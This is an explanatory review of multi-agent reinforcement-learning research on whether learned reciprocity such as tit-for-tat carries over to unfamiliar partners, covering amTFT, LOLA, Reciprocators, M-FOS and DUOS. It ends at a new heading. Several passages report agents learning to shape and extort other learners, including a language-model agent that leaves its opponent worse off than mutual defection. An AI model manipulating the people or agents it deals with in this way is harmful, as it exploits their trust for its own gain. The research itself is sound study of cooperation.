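# Whether reciprocity learned in multi-agent reinforcement learning generalizes to unfamiliar partners

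## What does it mean to reciprocate, and who counts as an unfamiliar partner?

An agent reciprocates when it bases its cooperation on how its partner has behaved, helping partners who have helped and refusing those who haven't. Researchers have trained software agents to do this, usually with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents share a simulated world and each learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Agents that train together for a long time adapt closely to one another, so reciprocity between them doesn't show that they would treat a stranger the same way.

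### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R; if both defect, each receives the punishment P. When one defects against a cooperator, the defector takes the temptation T and the cooperator is left with the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, used T=4, R=2, P=0 and S=−2, which gives this table (own payoff first, partner's second):

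| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

With these numbers, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 4, whatever the partner does. A player who expects a single meeting therefore does better by defecting, but if both players defect, each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. A social dilemma is any game in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

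Repeating the game can give players a reason to cooperate, provided they don't know when it will end. If both know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Baker avoided this in training by giving each round a 0.1 chance of being the last, so games averaged ten rounds.

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. To see when it sustains cooperation, suppose the partner plays it, and write w for the chance that another round follows. Tit-for-tat remembers only one move, so a player facing it is only ever in one of two situations: the partner is about to cooperate, or the partner is about to defect. The best reply in each situation is the same every time it comes up. That leaves three courses worth comparing, with these expected totals:

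- Cooperate throughout: R/(1−w).
- Defect throughout: T + wP/(1−w). The player gains T−R once and loses R−P in every later round.
- Alternate, defecting and then cooperating once to win the partner back: (T + wS)/(1−w²). The player gains T−R now and loses R−S in the next round.

Against a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating throughout does at least as well as constant defection when w, the chance of another round, is at least (T−R)/(T−P). It does at least as well as alternating between defection and cooperation when w is at least (T−R)/(R−S). Tit-for-tat is stable when w reaches the larger of these thresholds. With the payoffs above, both are 2/4, so w must be at least one half. At exactly one half, all three strategies are worth 4. At Baker's 0.9, cooperation is worth 20, alternation about 11.6 and constant defection still 4.

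Above the threshold, two tit-for-tat players have no reason to change strategy. Neither do two players who always defect, since a player who cooperates alone loses 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry points out that tit-for-tat is not the only strategy in equilibrium with itself. The payoffs allow both outcomes, and which one a pair of learning agents reaches depends on how they learn.

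Two tit-for-tat players cooperate on every move, and so do two players who would cooperate with anybody, so an observer can't distinguish the two pairs by their moves. Telling them apart requires a partner who defects. Baker therefore paired trained agents with one fixed policy that always defects and another that always cooperates, and compared how often the agents defected against each.

Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous in the 1980s with two tournaments in which programs that people had submitted played the repeated game against one another. Tit-for-tat won both the first, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code of the second tournament running again and replayed it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. But the field suited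 it, because entrants already knew the result of the first tournament, many had written programs to cooperate with rules like tit-for-tat, and the players cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues expanded the field to 272 strategies, tit-for-tat fell out of the top 16, and 11 of those 16 were strategies tuned by a learning algorithm.

Mistakes also hurt tit-for-tat. If two tit-for-tat players each occasionally make the wrong move, one mistake sets off a long run of retaliation, and over a long game their average payoff falls to that of two players choosing at random. With the payoffs above, that is 1 a round, half of what steady cooperation brings. How well reciprocity works therefore depends on the partner, even for a four-line rule that involves no training.

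### Cooperation as a long course of action

Outside the matrix game, cooperating usually takes more than one move. Reinforcement-learning researchers describe an agent by its policy, the rule it uses to turn what it has observed into actions. This rule is usually a neural network. Early in training the agent acts more or less at random, and the learning algorithm then gradually shifts the policy toward actions that led to more reward.

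The formal setting is a Markov game. It has a set of states, a function that determines how much of the state each player sees, a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state once everyone has acted, and a reward for each player. Player i tries to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ rᵢ(t), the sum of its rewards over time, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. γ plays the same mathematical role as w above. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the special case with one state and two actions.

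Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended the idea of a dilemma to these richer worlds. The researcher chooses one set of policies that count as cooperative and another that count as defecting, plays them against each other for whole episodes, and enters the long-run returns in a two-by-two table like the one above. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the table satisfies R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and there is at least one motive for defecting, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). Cooperation here is a property of policies, not single steps, and it comes in degrees, so the researcher has to decide which policies count as cooperative. In a game about gathering apples, Leibo and colleagues classified policies by how often an agent fired a beam that temporarily removes its rival from play.

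Clean Up is an example of such a game. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) put five agents in a world with an apple field and a distant water supply that feeds it. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. Waste builds up in the water and slows the growth of new apples, and every episode starts with just too much waste for any to grow, so someone has to clean. Cleaning earns nothing by itself, and as long as others do it, an agent earns more by staying among the apples. If they all stay there, none of them earns anything. To check that this is a dilemma, Hughes and colleagues took away some agents' ability to clean, gave the others a small share of the group's reward so that they would clean, and plotted what a cleaner and a free-rider each earned as the number of cleaners changed. In a companion game,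 Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked. Apples grow back faster where more are left nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers.

It is not obvious how to play tit-for-tat in Clean Up. An agent sees only a 15-by-15 patch around itself, so it has to judge from limited observations whether the others are doing their share, and decide over what period to judge them. If it responds to free-riding by refusing to clean, it punishes the other cleaners along with the free-riders. Players can also use a beam to fine a particular player. Unfamiliar partners are harder to judge, since they may do their share at times or in places that the agent has never learned to recognise as cooperation.

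### Degrees of unfamiliarity

Self-play means testing an agent with copies of itself or with the agents it trained alongside. Cross-play means testing agents from separate training runs together. In the mildest version, the runs use the same algorithm and differ only in the random seed from which training starts. Even these partners can be unfamiliar to each other. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that agents trained by one method coordinated with themselves but failed with every other agent trained the same way.

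Experiments of this kind aim at zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a new partner immediately, without further training or prior agreement. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up: the parties agree on a learning rule, each runs it independently without agreeing on random seeds, and their agents meet only after training. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do worse with partners trained on a different implementation of the same rule than with partners that differ only in seed. The study varied details of the code, such as how the network is initialized and how the learning rate changes, and trained 176 policies in 22 versions, of which it kept the 11 that played competently. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners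 from another, which is no meaningful gap. A new seed and a new implementation can therefore count as the same degree of unfamiliarity for now, though the evidence covers only one method in one purely cooperative game, where no player has a reason to defect.

A partner trained with a different algorithm is even less familiar. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) calls this pairing *inter-algorithm cross-play*. It also contrasts zero-shot coordination with ad hoc teamwork, the problem of building one agent that can join teammates it did not train with and does not control. Under the zero-shot rule, an agent may not change its policy when it meets a new partner, but a fixed policy can still react to what the partner does. Tit-for-tat, for example, is a fixed policy that copies the partner's previous move in every round after the first.

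Scripted bots also belong at this distance. They are convenient held-out co-players (partners the agent meets only in testing) because the experimenter knows exactly what they will do and can interpret the agent's response accordingly.

People are even less familiar partners. They make mistakes, differ from one another, and bring expectations that did not come from training. Because testing with people is slow and expensive, Hu and colleagues offer cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs of the same training method, as a cheaper proxy. An agent that fails in cross-play will probably fail with people too, but success in cross-play is much weaker evidence that it will succeed with people.

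The last kind of unfamiliarity is a change in the game itself. Most of the agents in this literature cannot be tested on this. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, which presents a suite of tests with unfamiliar co-players, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) note that policies do not transfer from one of the suite's worlds to another, because what an agent sees and can do may differ between them. A network trained on Clean Up, for example, may be unable to process a different map's observations. Language models are the exception, since anyone can describe a new game to them in words.

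These degrees measure how far apart two players' origins are, not how differently they behave. An agent trained among cooperators already knows the behaviour of a bot that always cooperates, even if it has never met that bot, whereas a sibling from another seed that happens to defect presents it with new behaviour. Melting Pot similarly notes that agents do well on its tests only if training has already explored behaviour like that of the unfamiliar partners. A good test reports both whether the agent has met the partner before and whether it has met that kind of behaviour.

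### What "generalizes" can mean

A report that an agent's reciprocity generalized to strangers may mean that the agent still scored well, that its partners did well too, or that it helps even when helping does not increase its own reward. The last would be evidence of a prosocial disposition, a tendency to benefit others that persists across partners and situations. Melting Pot's main score covers only the rewards of the agents under test, and outcomes for the strangers are a secondary measure.

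The payoffs from the start of the section show how far these can come apart. Take games that happen to last ten rounds, with neither player able to foresee the end, and compare tit-for-tat with the best response to each stranger, meaning the policy that earns the most against that partner (agent's total first, partner's second):

| The stranger | Agent plays tit-for-tat | Agent plays the best response |
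|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 20, 20 | 40, −20 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| Always defects | −2, 4 | 0, 0 |

An agent that could immediately identify its partner would earn 60 across the three games, while its partners would earn a combined total of zero. Tit-for-tat earns 38 and its partners earn 44. So if earnings are the test, the agent that exploits the unconditional cooperator generalizes better. Against a partner who reciprocates, the two agents are indistinguishable. Adaptive Pavlov, which beat tit-for-tat in a 2005 rerun of Axelrod's contest, is a practical example of a strategy that can look like reciprocity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it plays tit-for-tat for six rounds to identify its opponent, then switches to whatever its designer thought best against that type.

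Evidence of a disposition to help has to come from cases where no return is possible, such as a round that both players know is the last, or a partner who cannot retaliate. Even in these cases, restraint is not proof of kindness. In the top row of the table, tit-for-tat passes up 20 points that it could have taken from a defenceless partner, but it never defects first, so its play never reveals that the partner is defenceless. David Hume described two farmers who would both profit from helping with each other's harvest. One says, "I have no kindness for you, and know you have as little for me", and both lose their crops because they don't trust each other. If they expected to be neighbours for many more seasons, they could help each other every year on tit-for-tat terms and still feel no kindness.

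The difference between helping and caring also matters in a dispute about advanced AI. Some people hope that training an AI among many agents, with social problems to solve, would give it something like human kindness as one of its basic goals. *Niceness is unnatural*, by Nate Soares, argues against this hope on the grounds that there are many ways to get the benefits kindness gave our ancestors without being kind. A reader replied in the comments that the field should run experiments instead of arguing the point. Training agents in social dilemmas is a small version of that experiment. It would support Soares's view if the agents stopped helping once a partner could no longer return the help. If they kept helping when they could easily have noticed that it didn't benefit them, that would be at least one example of what the others hope for, though in agents far simpler than the AI in dispute.

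## How do learning agents come to play tit-for-tat?

When two agents learn the repeated prisoner's dilemma by trial and error, each seeking its own reward, they usually settle into mutual defection, even though both could learn tit-for-tat and earn more reward. Researchers have found three ways to produce tit-for-tat: assembling it from separately trained parts, adding a reward for reciprocating, and making each agent take account of how its partner learns. The choice of method matters when agents meet unfamiliar partners, because each method relies on knowing different things about the partner.

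### Why naive learners defect

A naive learner improves its own reward and treats the other agents as a fixed part of its surroundings. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that define the two agents' policies, such as the weights of their networks, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the total reward agent 1 can expect when those policies meet. After each batch of games, agent 1 takes a small step of size δ in the direction that raises V₁ fastest, as if θ₂ would never change:

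θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₁ is the rate of change with respect to θ₁. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 pairs of such learners on a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. This game is Baker's with every payoff halved and then lowered by 2. The pairs averaged −1.98 a round, which is almost pure defection.

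*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a short derivation of why. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. Two probabilities describe a player: p, the chance that it cooperates after the partner cooperated, and q, the chance that it cooperates after the partner defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly the player reciprocates. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, while players who always cooperate or always defect have r = 0.

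If agent 1 cooperates in a share x₁ of rounds, then in the long run agent 2 cooperates in a share x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁. Agent 1's average payoff per round is bx₂ − cx₁. Each unit increase in x₁ lowers that payoff by c directly and raises it by br₂ through agent 2's response, so cooperating more benefits agent 1 only if its partner's reciprocity, r₂, is greater than c/b. With Baker's payoffs (b = 4, c = 2), r₂ has to exceed one half.

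An untrained partner rarely reciprocates that strongly. If p and q each start at a uniformly random value between 0 and 1, r averages zero and exceeds one half in only one case out of eight. A typical learner therefore first learns to cooperate less, whatever its partner just did, and its partner learns the same. This decline reinforces itself because r can never be larger than p, so once an agent's p drops below c/b, no partner has a reason to cooperate with it.

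Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested whether agents would learn to cooperate under more favorable conditions. Their agents could remember the previous round, which is enough to play tit-for-tat, and began each game as though both had just cooperated. Each round had only a 5% chance of being the last. But cooperation emerged reliably only when the payoffs were changed to make cooperating the better move in every round, so that the game was no longer a dilemma. Tit-for-tat can evolve in a population of defectors because a few tit-for-tat players meet one another and prosper, whereas a learner whose only partner defects has no such player to meet.

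Selfish learners can still end up cooperating, though. Wolfe and Plotkin also simulated 2,500 learners, each playing all the others. When everyone learned at the same speed, the whole population ended in defection. When speeds varied, it ended in generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and, with their payoffs, forgives about half of all defections. In both populations forgiveness, q, first fell to almost zero. In the mixed-speed population, the slow learners that had started with a high p still had it at that point, so their reciprocity was now above the threshold and the others gained by cooperating. A pair has no such group of slow learners, and most of the research below is about pairs.

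### Assembling tit-for-tat from trained parts

Lerer and Peysakhovich's solution, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), uses a hand-written rule for reciprocity and learning for the rest. Their main test game is Coins, in which two players move around a 5-by-5 board where coins of two colours appear. Picking up any coin earns a player one point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

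They first train two pairs of agents in self-play. In one pair each agent maximises its own points, and the result is a defecting policy that grabs every coin. In the other, each agent's reward is the sum of both players' points, and the result is a cooperative policy that takes only its own colour. When the finished agent meets a partner, it proceeds as follows:

1. It plays the cooperative policy and compares each of the partner's moves with the move the cooperative policy would have made in the partner's place.
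2. If the two differ, it simulates the game forward many times from each move, with both players cooperating from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is what the partner gained by deviating, and the agent adds this to a running debit.
3. Once the debit passes a threshold, it simulates again to find how many turns of defection would cost the partner more than the debit.
4. It defects for that many turns, clears the debit and goes back to cooperating.

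The last step makes amTFT more forgiving than ordinary tit-for-tat, since the punishment ends even if the partner doesn't cooperate during it. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner who knew everything about the agent would do best by cooperating whenever the agent does, provided the agent's estimates are exact and mutual defection is bad enough for the partner compared with mutual cooperation.

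In Coins, the estimates were good enough for amTFT to work. Two amTFT agents earned 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators. Against the defecting policy, amTFT lost 14 points, while an unconditional cooperator lost 56. amTFT's partner earned 65 points by cooperating but only 32 by defecting.

The most useful result about unfamiliar partners came from Grim, a rival agent built from the same two policies as amTFT. Grim counts any move that differs from its own cooperative policy as a defection, even if the move is just another harmless way to walk to a coin, and then defects for the rest of the game. Two Grim agents earned 2 points each. amTFT instead measures what a move is worth to the partner, so it can tolerate a partner who cooperates in a different style.

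An amTFT agent needs a simulator of the game and knowledge of the partner's rewards, but not the partner's policy or learning rule. Its switching rule isn't trained against any opponent, so in that sense every opponent is new to it. But the opponents in the tournament all came from the same two training schedules. The one real outsider was a selfish learner that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained from scratch against a fixed amTFT agent in Coins. It learned to cooperate, whereas learners facing a fixed cooperator or a fixed defector learned to grab everything. The two researchers couldn't get the same experiment to work in their second game, a version of Pong, because training was unstable. The method also assumes that the partner shares the agent's idea of cooperation, including how to divide the gains. That assumption can fail if the two have different standards of fairness.

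Knowing the partner's rewards is a lot to ask. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, removed the requirement in October 2026 with a trick of perspective. Reinforcement learners often keep a Q-function, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from a given pair of moves. The new method also trains a model that predicts how the partner will respond to each move the agent might make. It then evaluates the agent's own Q-function a second time with the two players' places swapped:

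Qᶜ = Q(s, own move, partner's move) + α Q(s, partner's predicted move, own move)

Here s is the state of the game and α is the weight on the second term. That term stands in for the partner's reward by estimating what the agent would expect to earn in the partner's position. Learning to maximise Qᶜ produces a cooperative policy. Changing the plus to a minus produces a policy that tries to lower the partner's reward, whereas amTFT's defecting policy is only selfish. The agent switches between the two policies much as amTFT does, but it tallies its own losses from the partner's moves rather than the partner's gains.

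Morri and colleagues chose as the opponent a learner trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), because PPO agents had cooperated least when paired with each other. In one version, they trained the agent's two policies beforehand in self-play and froze them. In the other, the agent learned both policies while playing the opponent. The table shows the two players' combined reward at the end of training.

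| Game | Two PPO learners | PPO with frozen agent | PPO with learning agent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the stag hunt, hunting together is best for both players but risky for one who tries it alone. In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10 and the lower bidder takes a small bonus from the higher one, so each wants to bid just below the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation depended on the threat of defection. An agent that used only the cooperative policy earned 0.7 a round, while the PPO learner earned 3.7.

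The results were less clear in a two-player version of Clean Up. Two PPO learners earned a combined 14, PPO with the switching agent 16, and PPO with the agent that always cooperates 18, all with wide margins of error. The switching agent tried to zap its partner about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 in self-play. A player who has been zapped out of action can't clean the river, and Morri and colleagues conclude that switching may help little where the main difficulty is dividing up the work.

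In the frozen version, the PPO learner counts as a held-out co-player because the agent's policies had never played with one. This is better evidence about strangers than most of this literature offers. However, the scores come from the end of the opponent's training, after it had thousands of games to learn what the agent punishes. They show that the agent can teach a stranger to cooperate, but not how well it would do in a first meeting with a partner who has fixed habits. The place-swapping also requires both players to have the same available actions and the same kind of incentives, although it still worked after changes to one player's payoffs.

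### Rewarding reciprocity

A second approach leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes what the agent wants. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained ordinary selfish agents, which they call innovators, alongside imitators that lose reward for being either nicer or nastier than the innovator:

extra reward = −(N(imitator) − N(innovator))²

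N is the niceness of an agent's recent behaviour. In one version the researchers defined it by hand, for instance as the amount of waste an agent had recently cleaned up. In the other, a network learned to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers the imitator's expected reward, compared with what the innovator usually does in that situation. N is then the sum of these effects, with older ones counting for less. The imitator runs its own behaviour through the same network to measure how nice it has been in return. In Coins, the network correctly singled out taking the imitator's coin, which it scored at −0.35 on average, and scored everything else at almost exactly zero.

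One way an agent might play tit-for-tat in Clean Up is to match another agent's niceness. A group of one innovator and four imitators cleaned more and earned far more than five selfish agents did. In a typical episode, the innovator went to the river from time to time and several imitators followed. The improvement depended on matching niceness, since imitators that merely copied the innovator's choice of actions did no better than selfish agents.

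The innovator was not rewarded for being nice. It had learned to clean because the imitators would clean less if it did. Eccles and colleagues then put several copies of the trained innovator together, without any imitators, and let them keep learning. Without partners that reciprocated, the copies soon cleaned less, and total reward fell.

The imitators don't need to see anyone's rewards, but they do need the innovator's observations and actions, which a stranger may not share. Eccles and colleagues held out no partners, so the imitators met only the innovators they trained with. New partners could be a problem because the network's estimates are unreliable for actions that the innovator seldom took. The researchers had to add a penalty to keep imitators from taking such actions, but the penalty doesn't apply to strangers. If a stranger cooperates in a way the training partner never did,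 the imitator's measure of niceness may be close to a guess.

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, designed agents called Reciprocators around a ledger. The influence of an action is the difference between what the other player can expect after it and what that player could have expected from the agent's usual behaviour. The Reciprocator adds up the partner's influence on itself, subtracts its own influence on the partner, and calls the result the balance. Its extra reward at each step is

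extra reward = balance × own influence on the partner

With Baker's payoffs, if only the current round counts and each player usually cooperates half the time, a partner who defects leaves the Reciprocator 2 points worse off than usual, so the balance is −2. If the Reciprocator then defects, its influence on the partner is also −2 and it earns an extra (−2) × (−2) = 4. If it cooperates, it loses 4. Defecting also returns the balance to zero, because the Reciprocator's own −2 is subtracted from it, so it has no reason to go on punishing. Favours work the same way with the signs reversed.

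Zhou and colleagues paired Reciprocators with several kinds of learner in the prisoner's dilemma, and in every pairing both players received close to −1 per round, the reward for full cooperation. In Coins, they tested Reciprocators only with naive learners and other Reciprocators, again with good results. A Reciprocator doesn't need to know how its partner learns, but it must observe the full state and every player's actions and rewards. Both players learned at the same time, so no test paired an already trained Reciprocator with a new partner.

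The ledger also gives no credit to a partner who always cooperates, because it measures influence as a departure from the partner's usual behaviour. In longer runs against a naive learner, Zhou and colleagues saw the partner's credit fade as its cooperation became predictable. The Reciprocator was then driven mainly by its ordinary selfish reward and began to exploit the partner. It returned to cooperating once the damage showed up in the ledger.

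Reciprocators also did worse in a later test. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, re-ran them in a prisoner's dilemma tournament with eight other learning methods. They could reproduce the original results with the released code but not with the published formula. The Reciprocator came seventh of nine in average reward, barely ahead of the naive learner. This suggests that its good results depend on which methods it plays against. The low score doesn't mean it failed to bring about cooperation, since several of the other methods were trained to exploit learners.

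Baker's method of randomised social preferences also changes the reward, giving agents a stake in one another's rewards that varies during training. It aims more directly at variety among partners.

### Shaping how the partner learns

A naive learner's mistake is to treat its partner as fixed when the partner is learning too. Opponent shaping is learning that takes into account how one's behaviour changes what the other agent will learn. Foerster and colleagues introduced it with LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness. A naive learner maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), but a LOLA agent maximises its reward after the opponent's next learning step:

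V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Δθ₂ is the step that a naive opponent would take, with step size η. For small steps the objective is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁, the present value plus whatever the opponent's change of policy will add. The important thing is that Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁, because what the opponent learns depends on how agent 1 plays. Differentiating through that step gives the LOLA update:

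θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first added term is the same one a naive learner uses. In the second, ∇₂V₁ describes which changes in the opponent's policy would benefit agent 1, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ describes how agent 1 can alter the direction in which the opponent learns. Their product moves agent 1 towards policies that make the opponent learn to help agent 1.

Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold explains why such policies look like tit-for-tat. The opponent learns to cooperate more when agent 1's reciprocity, r₁ = p₁ − q₁, is greater than c/b. Agent 1 earns more when the opponent cooperates, so the shaping term raises p₁, making agent 1 return cooperation more often, and lowers q₁, making it forgive defection less. At the extreme, p₁ = 1 and q₁ = 0, which is tit-for-tat. The naive part of the update still favours defection while the opponent isn't reciprocating, so the shaping term has to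 be strong enough to outweigh it.

Predicting the opponent's next step and responding to it as a given isn't enough to produce tit-for-tat. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) proved in *COLA* that a method called competitive gradient descent amounts to this kind of prediction, without the shaping term. In the prisoner's dilemma, the method led to mutual defection.

With exact gradients, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, and Foerster and colleagues reported a tit-for-tat frequency of 81%. The frequency was 66% when the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games. In Coins, pairs of LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's network weights directly, and about 60% when they had to infer the opponent's policy from its moves. Naive learners took coins of either colour indiscriminately.

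LOLA therefore needs information about its partner's policy, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also tested it against other learning algorithms in a round-robin tournament of the prisoner's dilemma. LOLA earned the highest average return, so it can cope with some learners that don't fit its assumptions. But here too the players learned during the match.

LOLA's assumption that its partner learns naively is false when the partner is another LOLA agent. Willi and colleagues trained a version in which the two agents' expectations of each other are consistent. It earned nearly the best possible total in the prisoner's dilemma but did not find tit-for-tat, the strategy that made LOLA famous. In other games, the false assumption can lead to very low scores. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, tested LOLA on Chicken, in which two drivers head for each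 other and each hopes the other will swerve. A LOLA agent learns to drive straight because a naive opponent will learn to swerve. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96, close to the −100 that each driver gets for a crash.

### The same method learns to extort

The LOLA objective has no term for cooperation. It rewards agent 1 for shaping the opponent's learning to agent 1's benefit, and tit-for-tat is only one way to do that. LOLA accounts for a single step of the opponent's learning, while Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, accounts for many more. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS learned to extort naive learners.

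M-FOS treats the opponent's whole training as one long game. In each move of this game, the agent chooses a policy for the next episode of the prisoner's dilemma. The opponent learns from that episode, then the agent chooses again, and this repeats a hundred times. A standard search or reinforcement-learning method finds the way of choosing policies that earns the highest total reward. The agent needs no formula for the opponent's learning, but it must be able to practice against that opponent repeatedly, restarting it from scratch each time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent also sees the opponent's current policy.

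The table shows each agent's average reward per round, followed by its partner's. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and mutual defection gives each −2. The first two rows are from Lu and colleagues, and the last is from Zhou and colleagues.

| | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LOLA** | −1.30, −1.52 | −1.09, −1.09 | −1.09, −1.09 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.73, −2.09 | −1.01, −1.01 |
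| **Reciprocator** | −1.03, −1.06 | −1.05, −1.08 | −1.06, −1.06 |

M-FOS left the naive learner worse off than if both had always defected. It played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between defection and a policy close to extortion, in which the opponent still gains by cooperating more but the extortioner gets most of the benefit. The naive learner adjusts only a little after each episode, so it was always responding to the previous policy. Against an opponent that could see the next policy and respond almost perfectly, M-FOS settled on a form of extortion that William Press and Freeman Dyson had described mathematically in 2012.

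In the opening episodes alone, this agent looked like a reciprocator. With a copy of itself, it did end up near tit-for-tat, after a training schedule that began with naive learners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. Whether M-FOS learns reciprocity or exploitation depends on its training partners. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners were almost the worst of the nine methods at cooperating with their own copies, while those trained on the mixed schedule came close to full cooperation.

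Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately against each kind of opponent in the table, so none of these results involves an opponent it had not trained against. M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA when they trained it with a genetic algorithm, but with PPO each side ended at about −1. In Coins, M-FOS also beat a PPO learner by a wide margin. According to Zhou and colleagues, it wins mostly because long practice lets it reach the coins first, and it does little to change which coins the learner tries to pick up.

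The same pattern appears in newer work. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language-model agent trained to shape its opponent earned 3.96 per step in the prisoner's dilemma. The opponent earned 0.1, less than it would have earned from mutual defection. Other methods derived from LOLA, such as Advantage Alignment, use estimates of the opponent's expected returns.

Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, comes closest to a shaper designed for unfamiliar partners. It learns a rule for updating a policy, and once trained, the rule uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. DUOS trained with copies of itself, naive learners, and players that nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect, and later also with opponents trained to exploit it. It cooperated in 93% of rounds with copies of itself, and agents from different training seeds did about as well together. Against a naive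 learner, however, DUOS was cooperating in only 16% of rounds by the end, while the learner was cooperating in 93%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so the changes in DUOS's play had led the learner to cooperate.

DUOS took first place in the prisoner's dilemma, even though most of the other methods in the tournament played no part in its training. So a shaper can generalise to strangers in the sense of scoring well, though its behaviour towards the naive learner was not reciprocal. Lee and colleagues also moved the rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma to Chicken without retraining. There it met M-FOS and another shaper that had trained only on naive learners. None of the three would swerve, so DUOS's games against the other two mostly ended in crashes.

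### What to expect with strangers

These methods should fail with different kinds of strangers. If the stranger is a scripted bot or an agent that has finished learning, LOLA's extra term describes a learning step that will never happen, and any reward the agent gives up to influence that step is wasted. If the stranger learns by an unexpected rule, the term may push in the wrong direction, as it does when two LOLA agents play Chicken. M-FOS has no such term, but its strategy of exploiting the naive learner over many episodes works because that learner changes slowly and predictably. The strategy would fail against a partner that defects from the first exploitative episode onwards.

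Rules that respond to harm should carry over to strangers better than rules fitted to a particular learning algorithm, because they have less to get wrong. amTFT, for example, limits its losses against a defector that never learns. It also cooperates with a cooperator from another seed, another algorithm or a programmer's script, provided its simulations show that the partner's moves do no damage. The table above fits the prediction, since the Reciprocator treats all its partners there about equally well and M-FOS treats them very differently. This is weak support, because every partner in that table is a learner. Lee and colleagues' tournament, the widest comparison so far, included neither amTFT nor reciprocal Q-augmentation. The variety in DUOS's training could also matter more than the kind of rule it learned.

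To respond to harm, an agent also needs a standard for what its partner should have done, and each method takes that standard from familiar partners. amTFT uses the cooperative policy from self-play, while the niceness network and the Reciprocator's ledger both start from what a known partner usually does. This hardly matters in Coins, because there is only one sensible way to cooperate. In Clean Up, however, one agent may expect to clean while the other picks apples, and a stranger may expect the reverse. Each could then record the other as a defector, even though both are willing to cooperate.

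## Why do agents that work well with their training partners fail with strangers?

An agent can fail with a stranger even when neither has anything to gain by defecting. The clearest examples come from games of pure common interest, in which all players receive the same reward. Agents that play these games almost perfectly with their training partners often score very little with an equally skilled stranger. One reason is that the two have learned different conventions. Another is that the stranger's behaviour leads the agent into situations that never came up in its training.

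### The lever game

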